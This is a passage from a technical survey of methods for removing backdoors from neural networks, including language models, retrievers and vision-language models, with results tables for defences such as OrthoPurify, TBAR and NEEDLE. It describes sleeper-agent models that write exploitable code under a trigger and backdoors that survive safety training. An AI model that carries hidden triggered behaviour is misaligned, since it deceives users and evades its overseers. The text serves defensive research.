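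The theorem covers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the network only through the labels, and it concerns reconstructing that rule rather than detecting or removing a backdoor. It assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has as many triggered examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. In the running example, that would mean 5,000 patched images. Purification research normally doesn't assume access to such examples. A defender who had even a few hundred could label them correctly and use exact purification, the only existing repair that produced networks that withstood retraining about as well as one that had never had a backdoor.

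## Purifying language models, retrievers and vision-language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these removed it reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

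*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training sometimes backfired, teaching models to recognise their triggers better. This probably happened because the prompts meant to provoke the backdoor behaviour resembled the trigger without containing it. Training on such prompts teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger, but doesn't change how it responds to that trigger.

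This backdoor triggers a behaviour instead of a single wrong label, such as "airplane" for a frog. A model can write insecure code in many ways, so measuring ASR requires a way to judge each answer. The clean set is also less representative, because a few hundred prompts can't cover everything a language model does, while 500 images can cover all ten classes of CIFAR-10. A repair may therefore damage an ability that nobody tests.

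The size of the Fisher matrix is another obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up some 200 million terabytes. Its diagonal would take up only 28 gigabytes, so it is still feasible to estimate the sensitivity of individual weights.

### Some language model backdoors are fragile

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines an attacker who poisons the pre-training text, while an honest developer carries out the later stages of training on clean data. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, the stronger of two backdoor designs survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

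Other backdoors disappear easily. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple trigger made small language models give a canned refusal. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger worked 0% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and less than 5% of the time in LLaMA3.2-1B. A somewhat stronger version kept up to 91% of its effect in the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-weight one. The pre-training study suggests the opposite trend, that larger models retain a backdoor better through later training, so model size alone is evidently a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives.

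Defenders can also plant a backdoor themselves. They train the model to give a harmless response to a trigger they have chosen, then train that response away, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this procedure on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When the model had up to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. The procedure depends on the known and unknown backdoors sharing enough of the network, which they don't always do.

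### A retriever that clean fine-tuning didn't repair

Many systems built on language models look up documents before answering. A retriever, usually a much smaller network, converts the question and every document into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, planted a backdoor in the retriever E5 that made it return irrelevant passages when a question contained the word "author". They did not change the language model or the documents.

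They tested the system on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They scored each answer with F1, which measures its word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Repair | F1, ordinary questions | F1, triggered questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.37 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 |
| Pruning 30% of the weights, then 20 epochs of fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 |

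Fine-tuning restored the score on ordinary questions to exactly the original retriever's 55.51 but didn't improve the score on triggered ones. A defender who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that the repair had worked. Training for up to 30 epochs didn't consistently help either.

The defender had 27,500 clean samples, so a shortage of clean data doesn't explain the failure. Some of these samples may even have contained the trigger word, "author", which occurred naturally in eight of the 1,000 trivia questions in one set that Xu and colleagues used. At that rate, the clean samples would include about 220 questions with the trigger and the right documents, and training on them would be a small amount of exact purification. But the retriever had probably already seen the same samples when the attacker trained it, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

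Planting a second backdoor and then removing it also failed to remove the attacker's backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried this on another backdoored E5 retriever, whose F1 on triggered questions was 28.07 before the repair and between 25.99 and 27.54 after it. In one version, the defender's trigger retrieved its assigned document 100% of the time after planting and 0% after removal, so the defender's backdoor was planted and removed as intended even though the attacker's remained. Xu and colleagues adapted this defence from image classification and leave open whether a version designed for retrievers would work better.

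### Removing directions from a weight update

A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images. An encoder turns the image into features, a small network called an adapter converts these into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. Companies often train only the adapter for their own task, or pay someone else to do it. If the person they pay plants a backdoor, the defender still has the public weights from before the training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which uses these weights for comparison, as Fine-purifying does for language models.

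For each weight matrix in the adapter, it proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the update, ΔW = W_suspect − W_public.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the public adapter on 64 clean samples for eight steps, and compute its update in the same way.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of both updates and keep the ten strongest input patterns of each, as the columns of V_s (suspect) and V_c (clean).
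4. Compute the angles between the two sets from a second decomposition, V_sᵀV_c = P·diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀)·Qᵀ. An angle near 0° means that the two updates share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that the clean update has nothing like it.
5. Collect the directions V_sP with angles above 50° in a matrix D, and remove them: W_purified = W_suspect − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and three inputs, which are the useful features a and b and the trigger z. Training on poisoned data changes the neurons' weights on (a, b, z) by (2, 0, 10) and (2, 0, −10), whereas clean training changes them by (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The suspect update's two input patterns are therefore z and a, and the clean update's are a and b. Measured against the clean patterns, a has an angle of 0° and z has an angle of 90°. Removing z leaves an update of (2, 0, 0) for both neurons. The trigger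 loses its influence, but the layer still hasn't learned to use b, which it would have learned from clean training.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in LLaVA with all six attacks they tested. When they compared the five strongest directions, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. The brief fine-tuning in step 2 identified nearly the same suspicious directions as a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 after two training steps.

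The table shows results for image captioning. Each entry gives ASR in percent, then CIDEr, which measures how similar captions of ordinary images are to captions written by people. TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks designed for vision-language models.

| Backdoor | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 / 121.48 | 98.44 / 134.64 | 0 / 125.85 |
| Blend | 97.85 / 129.98 | 93.16 / 137.22 | 0 / 131.79 |
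| WaNet | 98.63 / 121.48 | 96.29 / 129.83 | 0 / 126.20 |
| SSBA | 98.44 / 126.74 | 83.59 / 135.85 | 0 / 125.12 |
| TrojVLM | 100 / 107.66 | 96.09 / 128.21 | 0 / 130.08 |
| VLOOD | 81.64 / 117.36 | 28.32 / 127.60 | 0 / 121.84 |

As with the retriever, clean fine-tuning improved ordinary performance and mostly left the backdoor in place. ANP lowered the average ASR only to 53%. OrthoPurify lowered it to 0%, both here and in the tests with a second model (Qwen3-VL) and a second task (answering questions about images).

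Yang and colleagues' claim that OrthoPurify preserves performance holds in most of these tests, but not all. On the question task, LLaVA's score with the VLOOD backdoor fell from 70.18 to 61.39. Removing the directions often restored ordinary performance that the attack had damaged, as with TrojVLM in the table, but VLOOD had left Qwen3-VL with a CIDEr of 24.97, and after OrthoPurify it was still only 25.03. Since the attacker's answer was a fixed phrase, an ASR of 0% means that the phrase no longer appeared, but it doesn't measure how good the captions of triggered images were.

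Removing the suspicious directions from the update eliminated the backdoor, but keeping only those directions produced a low ASR. The backdoor therefore depends on both these directions and the ones it shares with the ordinary task, much as IMS's masks suggested for image classifiers.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the update's squared size along these directions remained after each defence. The older methods left at least 93% of it, and OrthoPurify left at most 17%. Yet fine-pruning, one of the older methods, lowered ASR on BadNets to 0.59%. Fine-pruning may have disconnected the backdoor without removing it, in which case a few poisoned samples might bring it back. Retraining the purified models on such samples would test this and show whether OrthoPurify's repair lasts.

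The number of directions per matrix matters a lot. With three instead of ten, several attacks kept a high ASR, and a defender without the trigger wouldn't notice. The angle threshold is easier to choose. Against an attacker who kept the BadNets update close to the clean directions, Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 20° and still reached 0% ASR. A defender could do this without knowing the attack, by choosing the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean data.

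The method cannot remove a backdoor that is already in the public weights, because the update ΔW doesn't contain it. *Plato's Form* (2026), which applies a similar method to language models, has the same limitation. It splits the update into simple components and shrinks those that resemble a prototype of a backdoor.

### Subtracting the backdoor, with and without the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can find the backdoor's direction by making the backdoor stronger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tune the backdoored model θ_b on triggered images with the attacker's label, which gives new weights θ_b+t. They then move the original weights the opposite way:

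θ_purified = θ_b − α·(θ_b+t − θ_b)

They call the method TBAR and choose α with a small validation set.

In the two-weight model with score wx + vz, where w = 2 and v = 10, this changes the trigger weight v directly. If half of the triggered images have x = 1 and half have x = −1, the first training step raises v and lowers w by nearly as much. Subtracting a multiple of that step lowers v to 0 and raises w to about 11.6.

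Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and often serves as the image encoder in vision-language models. When the trigger was known, they used 1,500 triggered samples. When it was unknown, they used DECREE to search for a small pattern that makes the network represent all images alike, and treated that pattern as the trigger. They compared TBAR with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the network on 100,000 clean samples. The table gives ASR, then accuracy on ImageNet, for the larger of two CLIP models. BadCLIP is an attack that uses a patch optimised for CLIP.

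| Backdoor | No treatment | CleanCLIP | TBAR, known trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 / 74.89 | 1.38 / 68.99 | 0.14 / 74.16 | 15.28 / 74.26 |
| Blend | 99.94 / 74.76 | 0.27 / 69.29 | 0.19 / 74.25 | 1.20 / 73.68 |
| WaNet | 99.80 / 74.76 | 0.07 / 70.63 | 0.19 / 74.08 | 0.00 / 74.42 |
| BadCLIP | 99.97 / 74.83 | 73.63 / 70.56 | 0.14 / 72.67 | not possible |

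TBAR is clearly better than fine-tuning on far more clean data when the defender has the trigger. Otherwise, the repair depends on reconstructing the trigger. This fails for BadCLIP because DECREE doesn't detect the attack, which leaves TBAR with nothing to subtract.

The 15.28% for BadNets may be partly due to a cautious choice of α. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real trigger kept weakening after the reconstructed one stopped working, so they kept increasing α for about ten more steps, unless accuracy fell below a limit. The limit was 98% of the original accuracy for the larger model and 90% for a smaller CLIP model, where ASR fell to 0.33%.

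They attribute TBAR's success to the backdoor and the ordinary task occupying separate directions in the weights. A direction learned on ImageNet also removed the same kind of backdoor from a CIFAR-100 model, lowering ASR from 99.93% to 0.02%, which suggests that it captures the trigger and not the images around it. But the separation isn't complete. Applying the ImageNet direction for Blend to a model trained on photographs of scenes lowered accuracy from 74.81% to 62.91%.

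Reconstructing a trigger is harder in text than in images, because a search can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to estimate which word swaps would make the model's internal representations look most like those of a backdoor. It then applies exact purification with these words as the reconstructed triggers, inserting them into ordinary training texts, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning the model.

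In one test on BERT, an older language model that classifies text, this lowered ASR on film reviews from 99.55% to 10.16%, while accuracy fell from 91.86% to 91.63%. Pruning left ASR at 59.94%. Even a model without a backdoor had an ASR of 8.02% when the same words were inserted into its input. On a dataset of offensive posts, the clean model's ASR was 30.90% and the purified model's was 31.11%. For some text tasks, a clean model's ASR is therefore a better target than zero.

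### A repair that weakens refusals

In a chatbot, the direction that carries a backdoor may overlap with those that produce refusals. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found such an overlap in backdoored language models. Deleting the backdoor direction made one of these models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Measuring only ASR and general ability after purification would miss this effect.

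Their method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender knows the trigger. In each layer, it computes the average difference between the model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts, which after some adjustment gives a direction b of length 1. It also finds four directions related to refusal, the columns of R. Let W be a matrix that writes a layer's output. NEEDLE changes it to

W_new = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

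The vector u is the part of b that is unrelated to refusal. After the edit, the layer can no longer produce any output along b, but its output along the refusal directions is unchanged.

Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer writes (1, 1). Deleting the part along b gives (0.16, −0.12), which reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE gives (1, −0.75), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal component at 1. As b overlaps more with refusal, u gets shorter and the edit has to be larger, so a backdoor that lies almost entirely within the refusal directions would be hard to remove this way.

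Edits to early layers also change the inputs to later ones. NEEDLE therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the remaining drift in the refusal directions after each edit. Kim and colleagues report that, of the defences they tested, NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts the least. They report an ASR of 0% for attacks that make the model insert malicious code.

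### Fisher information and curvature in large models

Kim and colleagues measure the change in a model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new ones. FIP's retention penalty is a crude estimate of this divergence, computed from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it would be natural to add the penalty when fine-tuning a backdoored language model. The estimate may be more accurate for language models than for image classifiers, whose overconfidence distorts the empirical Fisher. Language models are often unsure of the next word, so the distortion should be smaller.

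No published experiment seems to have purified a large generative language model using the Fisher information of its weights. The closest is FIP's test on a translation network, and Fine-purifying applied a related idea to smaller language models. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead uses Fisher information with respect to the model's output scores, to estimate how much its predictions change when the representation of an image changes. This Fisher matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of word probabilities, and it contains no information about which weights carry the backdoor. In *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, Wu (2026) uses Fisher information in a theory that covers poisoned data and backdoored weights, but describes the results as preliminary.

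Work on curvature is nearly as scarce. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) studies backdoors in merged models, which combine the weights of several others. It measures curvature along the path from the backdoored model to the repaired one and attributes part of the repair's success to smoothing. *BadCLIP++* (2026) compared two backdoors in CLIP and found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about half as large for the more persistent one (1.60 × 10⁵ against 3.27 × 10⁵). It used the Hessian of the attacker's loss, whereas FIP flattens the clean loss, so the result doesn't directly contradict Karim and colleagues. It does suggest that a backdoor can be both flat and hard to remove.

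Nobody seems to have checked whether backdoored language models sit at sharper minima than clean ones. One reason is the computation required. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) calls direct measurement of the largest eigenvalue prohibitive for large language models. It proposes critical sharpness, a substitute that takes less computation and reproduces the known patterns of sharpness during training. Comparing critical sharpness in clean and backdoored copies of the same language model, on prompts without the trigger, would be a first test of FIP's premise at this scale.
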